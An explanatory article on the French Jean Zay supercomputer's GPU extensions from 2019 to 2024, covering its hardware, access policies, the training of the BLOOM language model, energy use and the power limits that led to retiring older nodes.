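# The Jean Zay supercomputer's GPU extensions, from the V100 partitions to the H100 upgrade of 2024

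## The 2019 machine and its V100 extensions, 2018 to 2021

Jean Zay is a French public supercomputer in Orsay, south-west of Paris. Researchers in universities and companies can use it free of charge if they publish their results. It opened in 2019 with 1,044 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI models, and a theoretical top speed of about 14 petaflops, or 14 million billion arithmetic operations per second. It gained more GPUs of the same generation in 2020 and newer ones in 2022 and 2024. By 2024, its theoretical top speed had reached 125.9 petaflops. It is named after Jean Zay (1904–1944), the education minister who founded the national research organisation CNRS with the physicist Jean Perrin.

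GENCI and IDRIS share responsibility for Jean Zay. GENCI, a company that the French state set up in 2007, buys the national supercomputers and allocates time on them. The state holds 49% of it, the atomic energy commission CEA and CNRS 20% each, the universities 10% and the computer science institute Inria 1%, and it has a budget of €39 million (Proux, Théodorou and Voury, *GENCI*, 2020). GENCI places its machines in three national computing centres. One of them, IDRIS, which CNRS founded in 1993, houses and operates Jean Zay. About forty people worked there, running the machine, training its users and helping them adapt their programs (IDRIS, 2020).

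### The founding decision

In March 2018 the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani, with Schoenauer and colleagues, published *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, a report on national AI policy. Among many other proposals, they recommended a supercomputer designed specifically for AI. President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy the same week, with €1.5 billion in funding over the presidential term, according to the research ministry, MESRI. The ministry then asked GENCI to find computing power for the country's AI researchers.

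Work began in early 2017 on replacing Ada and Turing, IDRIS's two IBM machines from 2012, which had a combined peak of 1.49 petaflops, according to IDRIS's *À la convergence du HPC et de l'IA* (2021). GENCI's *2025, année charnière pour l'Intelligence artificielle au service de la science* (2026) says the agency added the AI researchers' needs to the tender it was already running for IDRIS. Orsay would therefore probably have had a new supercomputer around 2019 even without an AI strategy. The strategy changed what went into the machine, but how many GPUs IDRIS would otherwise have received is unknown.

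The Villani report called for a machine dedicated entirely to AI. In the text on the AI for Humanity site, Villani and colleagues also warned against confusing two needs. Some AI research takes thousands of GPUs, but they called such cases "fairly rare" and thought a cloud service could supply the vast majority of applications, which need perhaps a few dozen. GENCI instead bought a single "converged" machine, one that serves both AI and numerical simulation. Simulation (of the climate, of combustion, of proteins in motion) is the traditional use of high-performance computing, or HPC, and GENCI's existing users depended on it.

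GENCI combined the two because its talks with AI researchers had shown that their hardware needs could overlap with those of the simulation community, and because one shared machine promised to save money and energy. The agency also hoped to bring together two groups of scientists who barely knew each other. Stéphane Requena, GENCI's technical director, also said in an interview for CNRS News' *Supercomputers* (2019) that the simulation community was going to need AI too, because telescopes, gene sequencers and simulations were producing more data than researchers could analyse in reasonable time by traditional methods.

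Many of the simulation programs that would share the machine could not run on GPUs, so GENCI bought a large number of servers without them. It also put AI specialists on the selection team for the first time, alongside its own staff and those of IDRIS. The team chose Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), and the parties signed the contract on 8 January 2019, the date that accompanies CNRS Images' *The new Jean Zay supercomputer at the IDRIS*. The trade publication The Next Platform reported a price of €25 million, including support.

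### Nodes, GPUs and petaflops

A supercomputer is a collection of servers, called nodes, that are connected by a fast network and each work on part of a problem. Every node in Jean Zay has ordinary processors (CPUs), which handle varied instructions well. Some nodes also have GPUs, which apply the same operation to many numbers at once. GPUs suit neural networks because training one is largely a matter of multiplying big tables of numbers. A group of identical nodes forms a partition, and users send their jobs to whichever partition fits their program.

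The first configuration had two partitions. Lavocat, Quentel and Proux (2019), all of GENCI, listed 1,528 nodes with CPUs only and 261 nodes with four GPUs each, for a total of 1,044 GPUs. The GPUs were the 32-gigabyte version of Nvidia's V100, a 2017 design. Both kinds of node had two 20-core Intel processors and 192 gigabytes of main memory. Each CPU node had one network link of 100 gigabits per second, and each GPU node had four. GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange results, and a slow network would leave them idle.

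IDRIS gives the CPU partition a peak performance of 4.89 petaflops, or 3.2 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) for each of its 1,528 nodes. Each V100 adds 7.8 teraflops, so a node with four of them reaches 4 × 7.8 + 3.2 = 34.4 teraflops, and 261 such nodes reach about 9 petaflops. GENCI describes the original machine as 5 petaflops of CPU nodes plus 9 of GPU nodes, while The Next Platform divides the same 14 petaflops into 6 and 8. GENCI counted by type of node, and The Next Platform apparently counted by type of chip, which moves the CPUs inside the GPU nodes to the CPU total. No real program reaches these peaks, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

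These totals also count only operations on 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant digits. Many simulations need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps, but neural networks tolerate much lower precision during training. The V100 has circuits for this, Tensor Cores, that multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits. With them it reaches 125 teraflops, sixteen times its 64-bit speed, which gave the 1,044 GPUs a peak of about 130 petaflops. The same hardware can therefore be listed at 14 or 130 petaflops, so anyone comparing Jean Zay with an AI cluster elsewhere has to check which precision was used for the other machine's figure.

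Because all 261 GPU nodes were alike, IDRIS could change how they were split between simulation and AI whenever demand shifted. In practice, convergence meant that AI researchers had a share of the GPUs but no cabinets permanently reserved for them.

HPE and IDRIS installed the machine in the first half of 2019. From July to October, thirty selected projects, eighteen in simulation and twelve in AI, had it largely to themselves for the Grand Challenges, a trial period in which a few teams accepted an unstable machine in exchange for the chance to use all of it. IDRIS's 2021 brochure gives the general opening as 1 November 2019, but Lavocat and colleagues reported on 11 October that normal service had begun on 1 October. The earlier date is probably right, with the last of the trials overlapping normal service.

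### The Facebook gift and the 770 GPUs

The first addition was a small one of 31 nodes with eight V100s each, or 248 GPUs, again with 32 gigabytes apiece. Twenty of the nodes had 384 gigabytes of main memory and the other eleven had 768, at least twice as much as the existing nodes. Jean-Philippe Proux, GENCI's head of operations, dated their arrival to March 2020 in a talk that year, *Les infrastructures pour le déploiement de l'IA en France et en Europe*. They raised the machine's performance from 13.9 petaflops to about 16.

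Facebook almost certainly paid for the 248 V100s added in 2020. Mark Zuckerberg had said in May 2018 that the company wished to support public AI research in France, and Proux and colleagues reported a gift of three million dollars to increase the computing power available for AI. IDRIS later said that the machine had grown to 28 petaflops because of Facebook's donation and the early purchase of an extension planned for 2021 or 2022. The larger of the two V100 additions in 2020 is clearly the planned extension, which leaves the 248 GPUs for the donation. The sum is also about right, at some $12,000 per GPU including its share of a server. This is an inference, but it is hard to see what else the gift could have bought.

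Sources differ on whether these nodes count as an "extension". GENCI's *New milestone for the French AI flagship, Jean Zay* (2024) calls that year's H100 upgrade the fourth extension since 2019. The A100s of 2022 would then be the third and the large V100 purchase of summer 2020 the second, which makes the 248 GPUs in the Facebook nodes the first. Proux also called them an extension at the time. IDRIS, however, grouped them with the original machine as "phase 1" and kept the word "extension" for the summer purchase. By that count, the H100s would be the third extension but the fourth phase. GENCI calls their partition "Jean Zay 4", so it may have turned a count of phases into a count of extensions.

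The gift also helps to explain the number of GPUs set aside for AI, which Proux gave in 2020 as 770, without a breakdown. Proux also put the gain from the eight-GPU nodes at 48% of GPU resources. Those nodes added 248 GPUs, which is 24% of the original 1,044 but 48% of half that number, 522. Adding 248 to 522 gives 770. Both figures therefore indicate that AI researchers began with half of the original GPUs and then received all of the new ones, as one would expect of a donation meant for AI.

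### The summer 2020 extension

The second addition more than doubled the number of GPUs, adding 1,404 V100s in 351 nodes of four and about 12 petaflops. In October 2019, GENCI's investment plan still scheduled the next extension at IDRIS for 2021. Bringing it forward let the agency buy the same chip again. IDRIS says the purpose was to keep the machine homogeneous, and a purchase in 2021 or 2022 might well have meant a different generation of GPU. IDRIS's director, Pierre-François Lavallée, wrote in GENCI's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) that the new nodes were installed in the spring and opened to a new round of Grand Challenges in July. Regular service followed in the autumn.

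| Part of the machine | Date | Nodes | V100 GPUs | Peak, 64-bit (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU nodes | 2019 | 1,528 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Four-GPU nodes, 32 GB per GPU | 2019 | 261 | 1,044 | 9.0 |
| Eight-GPU nodes, 32 GB per GPU | March 2020 | 31 | 248 | 2.0 |
| Four-GPU nodes, 16 GB per GPU | Summer 2020 | 351 | 1,404 | 12.1 |
| Total | | 2,171 | 2,696 | 28.0 |

GENCI's rounded figures add up to 28 petaflops (5 + 9 + 2 + 12). In 16-bit arithmetic, the 2,696 GPUs had a peak of about 337 petaflops. The enlarged machine covered 150 square metres, weighed 43 tonnes and would have ranked tenth among the world's supercomputers, according to CNRS's *Jean Zay, France's most powerful supercomputer for research* (2020).

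The new V100s had 16 gigabytes of memory each, half as much as the earlier ones, so the number of GPUs rose by 109% but their total memory by only 54%. This hardly mattered for many simulations but was more of a limitation in AI, because a model that does not fit in one GPU's memory has to be split across several, which requires extra programming and extra data traffic between them. Researchers with large models therefore had reason to prefer the older nodes.

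It is unclear whether the purchase was mainly for simulation or for AI. Requena had said in 2019 that the planned additions were chiefly for simulation, and that more capacity for AI would require further public money. Proux's figure of 770 GPUs for AI fits this, as it appears beside the full total of 2,696 and includes none of the 1,404 new ones. But the national AI research programme, announcing the extension in PNRIA's *Infolettre juillet 2020* (2020), presented the new GPUs as a way to speed up AI research and invited teams to scale up their models. Both accounts could be true, since the boundary between the two communities' GPUs was movable. Requena (2020) reported that after a year of operation, simulation and AI were using equal numbers of hours on the GPU nodes, while simulation used nearly all the hours on the CPU nodes.

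### Dynamic access

To attract AI researchers, GENCI needed a suitable way to grant computing time as well as the hardware. Its normal procedure, regular access, suited teams that planned long simulations well ahead. They applied in one of two calls a year, a committee of scientists in their discipline judged the proposal, and the grant lasted twelve months. The average award was five million core hours (a core hour is one CPU core used for one hour), and the project leader had to hold a permanent post. AI researchers, who had never used GENCI's machines before, tended to try an idea quickly, drop it or expand it, and work towards the next conference deadline. Doctoral students did much of the work but could not apply.

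In 2019 GENCI therefore created a second way to get computing time, called dynamic access, on the advice of ALLISTENE, an alliance of French research bodies in computing. It applied only to Jean Zay and only to people developing AI methods. They could apply at any time of year, and doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers could lead projects. Requests for less than 10,000 GPU hours (eight GPUs running for 52 days) and less than a tenth of the AI share needed no scientific review. An expert from GENCI's AI committee had to confirm larger requests. GENCI also waived its usual requirement that projects use their hours at a steady rate.

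Project approval took a few days, but opening a user account could still take weeks, so Proux advised researchers to do it well in advance. IDRIS formed an AI support team, with four engineers at first and ten planned. It installed the usual software, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and kept 25 common datasets, about ten million files in total, on the machine so that each team didn't have to upload its own copy.

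Researchers adopted it quickly. By 1 June 2020, eight months after it opened, GENCI had granted dynamic access to 257 projects, about 70 of which were active in any month. Their monthly requests had reached 700,000 GPU hours. Proux said that this exceeded capacity, and 770 GPUs running continuously for thirty days do supply only about 554,000. Actual use peaked in February and May, when the large conferences take submissions. GENCI has since raised the ceiling for dynamic access to 50,000 GPU hours a year.

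### What the first AI projects did

Most of the early AI work was in computer vision and language, and most of it was small. Requena reported that projects used between 4 and 48 GPUs on average, or one to twelve nodes. Villani and colleagues had been about right, since in its first year the national supercomputer mainly served people who needed a few dozen GPUs. Hundreds of such projects add up, so their size is no argument against having built the machine, but few AI teams were yet using what sets a supercomputer apart from a collection of smaller clusters.

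One of the AI Grand Challenges produced FlauBERT, a set of language models pre-trained on French text, which its developers released for others to use. A CEA team used Jean Zay to enter a contest run by Facebook's AI laboratory and the hospital network NYU Langone Health. Entrants used neural networks to reconstruct brain scans from incomplete MRI data, with the aim of shortening patients' time in the scanner. The team came second of nineteen. Maria Faury of CEA credited Jean Zay and dynamic access with results within fifteen days; under the older procedure, the team might still have been waiting for the next call.

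During the COVID-19 pandemic, Inria's OPIS team built a system to identify damaged lung tissue in chest scans, as part of a project to predict how ill hospital patients would become. The team compared candidate networks on Jean Zay and on local computers, using openly available scans. Because the project's own scans were patient data, the team used them for final training and testing on a separate server certified for health data.

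One simulation project used far more GPUs than these. Jean-Philip Piquemal's group at Sorbonne University used its Tinker-HP software to simulate the movements of a key coronavirus protein and find places where a drug might attach. The group wrote a multi-GPU version of the program and a sampling method that could spread the simulations over as many GPUs as were free, between 100 and 1,000 at a time on Jean Zay. The runs covered nearly 40 microseconds of the protein's motion and revealed potential new docking sites. AI training on hundreds of GPUs for months at a time came later, with BigScience, an international collaboration that ran its first trials on these V100s.

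## The A100 extension of 2022 and the training of BLOOM

On 17 November 2021, GENCI announced 416 more GPUs for Jean Zay. They were A100s, the generation after the V100, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and were housed in 52 eight-GPU HPE servers. The research ministry paid for them, according to GENCI's *A new partition dedicated to AI for the Jean Zay supercomputer* (2021). By then, more than 700 projects had used the machine for AI. Simulation and AI shared the V100s, but GENCI (2022) labelled the new partition as being for AI.

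### Counting the new capacity

GENCI gave the new total as 3,152 GPUs, which is 40 more than the 2,696 V100s and 416 A100s combined. HPCwire, which interviewed Requena, reported that the upgrade also included three servers with eight A100s each, of an earlier 40-gigabyte version, which accounts for 24 of the 40. The other 16 are probably V100s, because GENCI's slides for GDR EMILI (2025) list 1,060 GPUs in the oldest V100 partition instead of the original 1,044. It is unclear when or why IDRIS added them.

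| GPUs | Number | Memory per GPU | Peak, 16-bit (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, four per node | 1,060 | 32 GB | 132.5 |
| V100, four per node | 1,404 | 16 GB | 175.5 |
| V100, eight per node | 248 | 32 GB | 31.0 |
| A100, eight per node | 416 | 80 GB | 129.8 |
| A100, eight per node | 24 | 40 GB | 7.5 |
| Total | 3,152 | | 476.3 |

Requena said the extension would double the computing capacity available for AI. This is true if the starting point is the 770 V100s set aside for AI, a number GENCI still gave in 2022. An A100 has 2.5 times the 16-bit speed of a V100 (312 teraflops against 125) and 2.5 times the memory of the 32-gigabyte version. The 416 new GPUs were therefore equivalent to 1,040 V100s, which raised AI's capacity from 770 V100s to the equivalent of 1,810, a factor of 2.35. If AI was using half of all GPU hours, as Requena had reported in 2020, the factor was about 1.8.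 The extension added 39% to the combined capacity of all the V100s in the machine.

The official peak in 64-bit arithmetic rose from 28 petaflops to 36.85, the figure given in the 2024 press release *GENCI and CNRS choose Eviden*, published by wallstreet:online. GENCI credits the 52 new nodes with 8.2 petaflops, and the three 40-gigabyte nodes would add about 0.5. The 8.2 figure applies to programs that use the A100's Tensor Cores, which can multiply 64-bit numbers, unlike the V100's. Other programs get about half that. Data Center Dynamics reported that the A100s would take the machine from 14 petaflops to 28.3, but the V100s had already brought it to 28 in 2020.

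GENCI planned to install the servers in January 2022, but most users had to wait until at least the summer. Two IDRIS engineers presented the machine on 2 May (Peyrounette and Very, *Supercomputer Jean-Zay*, 2022), and the slides still listed the 52 nodes as "upcoming" (IDRIS, 2022). At the time, the BigScience project was using all of them, 48 for training and four as spares, and it did not finish until early July. *LeBenchmark 2.0* (2023), a study of French speech models, lists the 416 A100s as available to researchers in January 2023. General access therefore probably began in the second half of 2022.

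### What the A100 changed for large models

Training a model takes much more memory than storing it. For each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers), the GPUs hold a working copy, a more precise master copy, the latest correction and running averages of past corrections. *tr8 104B wide*, BigScience's notes on a trial model, puts the total at 18 bytes per parameter, or 1,872 gigabytes for 104 billion parameters. Holding this data would take at least 59 of the larger V100s, or 24 A100s, and intermediate results would need additional memory.

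A model that large has to be split in two ways. Whole layers can go to different nodes, which pass their results along in sequence. Individual layers can also be divided among several GPUs, which must then exchange data several times per layer. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* advises keeping such a group inside one node, because the network between nodes is too slow. Under this advice, a layer can be divided into at most four parts on a four-GPU node and eight on an eight-GPU node. Jean Zay's older eight-GPU nodes held too few V100s to train a model of this size quickly.

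The A100 also supports bfloat16, a number format that the V100 lacks. Google Brain designed it for Google's own AI chips, according to the Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*. On the V100, fast 16-bit training meant using float16, whose largest number is 65,504. Even the product of 256 and 256 exceeds this limit, and a single such overflow can ruin a training step. Bfloat16 also takes up 16 bits but uses eight of them for the exponent, as 32-bit numbers do, so it can reach about 3 × 10^38. In exchange, it keeps only two or three significant digits. This is precise enough for training because each step is a small, approximate correction, and the software adds up the corrections in 32 bits.

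### The failed trial on V100s

BigScience set out to build a large language model that anyone could download and study. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open-source AI software, started the project in 2021 with language researchers from France and a grant of computing time from GENCI. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries eventually registered to take part. At the time, companies had built nearly all models of this size, and most kept them private.

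The group first trained smaller models on the V100s, then one of 104 billion parameters. The larger model's logs, in BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* (2021), date from September 2021. Hugging Face called that run "a complete failure" after several months of work. The model's error would fall normally and then shoot up, often without recovering. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) gives the float16 number format as the suspected cause. The group tried changing several training settings without success, but training became more stable with an extra normalisation step near the model's input, which keeps the numbers in a fixed range.

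According to BigScience's accounts, the failed 104-billion-parameter model used 267 megawatt-hours of electricity. At the V100's rated 300 watts, that is about 890,000 GPU hours, which would have taken all 770 V100s reserved for AI seven weeks.

With bfloat16 on the A100s, the instability disappeared. The final run had one spike in its error and quickly recovered. The two runs differed in other ways too, so this was not a controlled test, but the engineers who trained Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model had also advised BigScience against float16. Training such large models in float16 was risky but not impossible, and Meta completed the 175-billion-parameter OPT that way, with great difficulty. BigScience also kept the extra normalisation step as a precaution, although its own experiments had shown that it slightly harmed the model's performance on unfamiliar tasks. Le Scao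 and colleagues later thought that bfloat16 might have made the step unnecessary.

### Training BLOOM

The final model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group chose the model's size and design to fit a budget of a million A100 hours. The training text covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. English made up 30% of it and French 13%.

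Training began on 11 March 2022, according to BigScience (2022). The team had received access to the A100s only at the last moment, and some software faults appeared only when all 48 nodes ran together. One copy of the model occupied 48 GPUs and about 60 gigabytes on each, nearly twice what a V100 can hold. The 384 GPUs therefore held eight copies, which processed different text and combined their corrections after every step. The run lasted 118 days, used 1,082,990 GPU hours and processed 366 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

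The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which counts two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. For BLOOM this gives 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion, or about 3.9 × 10^23 operations. BigScience reported a speed of about 150 teraflops per GPU. At that speed, 384 GPUs would have finished in 78 days, but the run took 118.

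Most of the difference probably comes from activation checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. It adds about two operations per parameter and token, which raises the total to 5.2 × 10^23 operations and the time to 104 days. BigScience used it for the 104-billion-parameter trial and almost certainly for BLOOM, which ran on the same software. Hardware faults explain part of the remaining two weeks. One or two GPUs failed every week, and each failure lost about an hour and a half of training. A few other problems stopped the run for five to ten hours at a time. These losses add up to a few days at most, so the GPUs must also have run below their reported speed some of the time.

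The fastest configuration reached 156 teraflops per GPU, half the A100's peak. If repeated calculations and stoppages count as lost time, the average over the whole run was about 99 teraflops, or 32% of peak.

### Energy and emissions

In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) estimated that the GPUs used 433 megawatt-hours during the final run, causing 24.7 tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions. They multiplied the GPU hours by the A100's rated 400 watts to get the energy used, then multiplied that by 57 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour for French electricity, which is mostly nuclear. They then added 14.6 tonnes for the power the partition draws even when idle and 11.2 tonnes for manufacturing the servers and GPUs, for a total of 50.5 tonnes.

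That total is probably a little too high. Luccioni and colleagues added the partition's measured idle power, 91 kilowatts, to the GPUs' full rated power, which already includes what a GPU draws when idle. Their total therefore implies 690 megawatt-hours of electricity. They also measured the partition's power during training at 200 kilowatts, which comes to about 568 megawatt-hours over 118 days. With that figure, the electricity accounts for 32 tonnes instead of 39, and the whole run for about 44.

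Other published figures range from 25 to 220 tonnes. Le Scao and colleagues gave 81, mainly because they attributed 45 tonnes to idle consumption. Luccioni and colleagues are the better source because they explain their measurements. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its own language models, gives 27 tonnes for electricity alone. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) gives 220, which it attributes to its assumptions about the training location and how the electricity was generated.

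BLOOM's training emissions were low because the French grid is low-carbon. Training OPT took less electricity, 324 megawatt-hours, but emitted 70 tonnes because its grid was four times as carbon-intensive. At the US average carbon intensity of 385 grams per kilowatt-hour, generating BLOOM's 433 megawatt-hours would have emitted 167 tonnes.

The final training run used only 37% of the electricity that BigScience's computing on Jean Zay required. The whole project used 2.2 million V100 hours and 1.24 million A100 hours. Counting one A100 hour as 2.5 V100 hours gives a total of 5.3 million V100 hours, which may be the origin of the "5 million hours" that GENCI gave for BLOOM.

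### How good BLOOM was

BLOOM was a respectable but not a leading model when it came out. On HELM, a set of English-language tests run at Stanford University, it was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 from 2020 and less accurate than OPT and newer models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Le Scao and colleagues found that BLOOM generally trailed OPT on English language-understanding tasks when given no examples but matched or beat it when given one.

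BLOOM's strength was its range of languages. Given a single example, it translated between several major languages about as well as M2M-100, a much smaller model built for translation, and sometimes better. It did badly in languages with little text in its training data, and its translations between Swahili and Yoruba were almost useless.

Research published during the training run suggested that BLOOM's design used compute inefficiently. DeepMind's Hoffmann and colleagues found that a given amount of compute is better used to train a smaller model on much more text, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. BLOOM had two tokens per parameter, and by that rule the same compute would have been better used on a model of about 57 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. BigScience could no longer change the model's size, but it extended the training by 25 billion tokens, repeating text already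 used in training. BLOOM was outdated by February 2023, when Meta released a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters that beat GPT-3 on most tests.

BLOOM was more successful as a test of public computing. A state-owned machine trained a model of GPT-3's size, on schedule, with computing that would have cost $2–5 million from a cloud provider, according to the model description reproduced by PaddleNLP. Anyone could download the model and its code, under a licence that ruled out 13 kinds of use, and BigScience was able to release 223 of the 498 datasets in the training text. But the project needed more than Jean Zay's GPUs. Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training, and engineers from Microsoft and Nvidia helped with the software. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) guided the choice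 of design, but BigScience ran its main experiments on Google's chips and only early trials on Jean Zay. The project also occupied the entire new partition for nearly four months.

Later projects on the A100s were smaller. The LeBenchmark team used them for its largest French speech model, after training most of the others on V100s. Faysse, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) trained CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 30 of the 52 nodes. Training took 17 days and 99,648 GPU hours, less than a tenth of BLOOM's total. CroissantLLM has less than 1% of BLOOM's parameters, but they trained it on 3 trillion tokens, eight times as many as BLOOM.

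## The H100 extension, 2023 to 2024

On 14 June 2023, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, President Macron announced public support for generative AI. GENCI received €40 million to extend Jean Zay from France 2030, a €54 billion state investment plan. According to CNRS, another €10 million went to the national AI research programme, mainly for the CNRS engineers who help AI teams use the machine.

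The extension cost €40 million, which Philippe Lavocat, then head of GENCI, said was as much as the state had invested in the whole of Jean Zay up to that point. It added 1,456 H100s, the generation of Nvidia GPU after the A100, at about €27,500 each, including their share of the servers, network and storage. GENCI wanted researchers and companies to be able to train foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that can be adapted to many tasks. Without the extension, another project of BLOOM's size would again have kept everyone else off the A100 partition.

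### From the announcement to general use

GENCI and IDRIS chose the supplier through a competitive dialogue, a public tender in which the buyer discusses its needs with the candidates before they make their final offers. They selected Eviden, part of the French group Atos, in mid-February 2024, according to GENCI's *Rapport d'activités 2024*, and awarded the contract in March. HPE had built all the earlier parts of the machine. French ministers presented the purchase as a step towards "sovereign" AI, although American companies supplied the main components, with Nvidia providing the GPUs and network, Intel the processors and DDN the storage.

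Installation took about four months. In May, GENCI (2024) still expected the new partition to start in early June, but the thirteen Grand Challenges projects began in July. GENCI opened the partition to other users in early October 2024. It also postponed the purchase of Dalia, a small separate AI machine at IDRIS, because of the work on Jean Zay.

The official inauguration followed on 13 May 2025, seven months after general use began. GENCI's *Annual Report* for 2025 says the extension became "fully operational" in December 2025. The French version, *Rapport d'activités 2025*, gives the same date, so this is not a translation error, but the date is almost certainly wrong. Elsewhere in the report, GENCI's shareholders date the increase in power to 2024 and the inauguration to May 2025. IDRIS's director, Pierre-François Lavallée, had written a year earlier that all approved users had had access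 since October 2024. The December date appears in an article about the Grand Challenges, and GENCI seems to have put its booklet on their results online that month, so its staff may have confused the two events.

### Nodes, network and storage

The extension consists of 364 nodes in 14 racks. Each node has four H100s, two 48-core Intel processors and 512 gigabytes of main memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of its own memory, the same as most of Jean Zay's A100s, so a large model still has to be spread over as many GPUs as before. The work goes faster, however, because the H100 has about three times the A100's 16-bit speed (Nvidia rates them at 989 and 312 teraflops). The A100 nodes have eight GPUs each, so teams cannot divide a layer as finely within an H100 node, but BLOOM needed each layer divided into only four parts.

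Each node has four network adapters, one per GPU, each rated at 400 gigabits per second. This speed matters most when copies of a model on different nodes combine their gradients. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradients take up 14 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. With the usual method, each node sends about twice that amount and receives as much. Four links at full speed carry 200 gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes at least 0.14 seconds. It would take at least 0.56 seconds on the V100 nodes of 2019, which had four links of 100 gigabits per second.

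The GPUs sit idle while they exchange data unless the software can overlap the exchange with other calculations. An H100 is about eight times as fast as a V100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but its link is only four times as fast, so communication can easily become the bottleneck. The gap may be wider, because *Jean Zay H100*, the machine's entry in the TOP500 world ranking of supercomputers, lists the links as NDR200, which runs at 200 gigabits per second rather than 400. Both figures could be correct if each pair of 400-gigabit adapters shares one network switch port.

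GENCI also replaced the storage. The new system has 4.3 petabytes (4.3 million gigabytes) of flash memory, about twice as much as before, and can read or write more than a terabyte per second. A second tier of hard disks holds 39 petabytes and transfers more than 300 gigabytes per second. All of Jean Zay's partitions can use both. The flash space is for temporary files, which IDRIS deletes after 30 days (Silva-Cuevas, 2025, *IDRIS / Jean Zay*).

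If all 1,456 H100s read data at once, the flash memory could supply about 690 megabytes per second to each GPU, and the disks about 210. Models trained on text need much less, but those trained on images, video or scientific measurements may need all of it, especially when the data is in millions of small files, which disks are slow to find.

Fast storage also limits how much work is lost to hardware faults. Teams regularly save the full state of a training run so they can restart it after a failure. Each save for BLOOM was about 2.3 terabytes. With no other users, the new flash memory could write that in a little over two seconds and the disks in about eight. At the failure rate of BLOOM's training, a run on all the H100s would have four to eight failures a week, so teams would need to save more often.

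### Cooling and reuse of heat

Water cools the processors and GPUs directly. It enters the older nodes at about 30°C and leaves at 35 to 41°C (Medeiros, 2023, *Jean Zay Exemple d'un supercalculateur écoresponsable*). At these temperatures, outdoor coolers can usually bring the water back to 30°C without refrigeration, which saves electricity. Eviden's H100 racks also use warm water.

The standard measure of a computing centre's energy overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity used divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. In November 2020, the warm-water part of Jean Zay had a PUE of 1.18, so cooling and power supply added 18% to the electricity its computers used. The equipment that relied on chilled water had a PUE of 1.53, and the whole machine had a PUE of 1.21.

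The warm water also feeds a heating network for new buildings on the Saclay plateau. In 2023, while construction was under way, Medeiros expected the network to recover 4,000 megawatt-hours of heat a year, enough for more than 1,000 new homes. This equals a little over a third of the machine's annual electricity use at its 2020 rate. After the extension, CNRS's *Jean Zay supercomputer* (2025) put the recovered heat at the equivalent of 1,500 households. At the roughly four megawatt-hours per home in Medeiros's estimate, that would be about 6,000 megawatt-hours a year.

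### The power limit and the retired nodes

IDRIS did not have enough electricity and cooling to keep all the old nodes. Its building could supply 2,500 kilowatts to computers, and before the extension Jean Zay drew about 1,400 kilowatts in normal operation and 2,400 at full load. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so the new GPUs could draw about 1,020 kilowatts, and the processors beside them about 250 more. Even with the old nodes in normal operation, the combined machine could have needed about 2,670 kilowatts.

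The centre planned to raise its limit to about 4,100 kilowatts, but only in 2025 or 2026. The president's announcement brought the purchase forward and left too little time to raise the limit first. IDRIS and Eviden strengthened the raised floor and extended the power supply and warm-water pipes, but IDRIS still had to dismantle part of the machine.

Early in 2024, the number of CPU nodes in Jean Zay fell from 1,528 to 720 and the number of V100s from 2,712 to 1,832, according to Proux (2024), in *Actualités GENCI (IA/Quantique/HPC) France et Europe*. Based on Medeiros's measurements of consumption per core and per GPU, the retired nodes drew about 630 kilowatts, not counting cooling. Removing them would have brought the estimated total down to about 2,040 kilowatts, well below the old limit.

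In *Le calcul au service de la connaissance*, Lechantre (2025) lists the GPUs that remained. The list does not include the 880 retired V100s or the 24 A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory. The retired V100s all had 16 gigabytes, so IDRIS kept the V100s that were more useful for large AI models, including those from 2019.

| Part of the machine | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU nodes | 1,528 nodes; 4.9 PFlop/s | 1,528 nodes; 4.9 PFlop/s | 1,528 nodes; 4.9 PFlop/s | 720 nodes; 2.3 PFlop/s |
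| V100 | 1,044 GPUs; 9.0 PFlop/s | 2,696 GPUs; 23.1 PFlop/s | 2,712 GPUs; 23.2 PFlop/s | 1,832 GPUs; 15.5 PFlop/s |
| A100 | none | none | 440 GPUs; 8.7 PFlop/s | 416 GPUs; 8.2 PFlop/s |
| H100 | none | none | none | 1,456 GPUs; 99.9 PFlop/s |
| Total | 1,044 GPUs; 13.9 PFlop/s | 2,696 GPUs; 28.0 PFlop/s | 3,152 GPUs; 36.85 PFlop/s | 3,704 GPUs; 125.9 PFlop/s |

The petaflops in the table are peak speeds in 64-bit arithmetic, and the GPU rows include the processors in the same nodes. IDRIS removed about 10.9 petaflops, or 29% of the old machine's total, and added 99.9. The number of GPUs rose by only 18%, so nearly all of the improvement came from faster chips.

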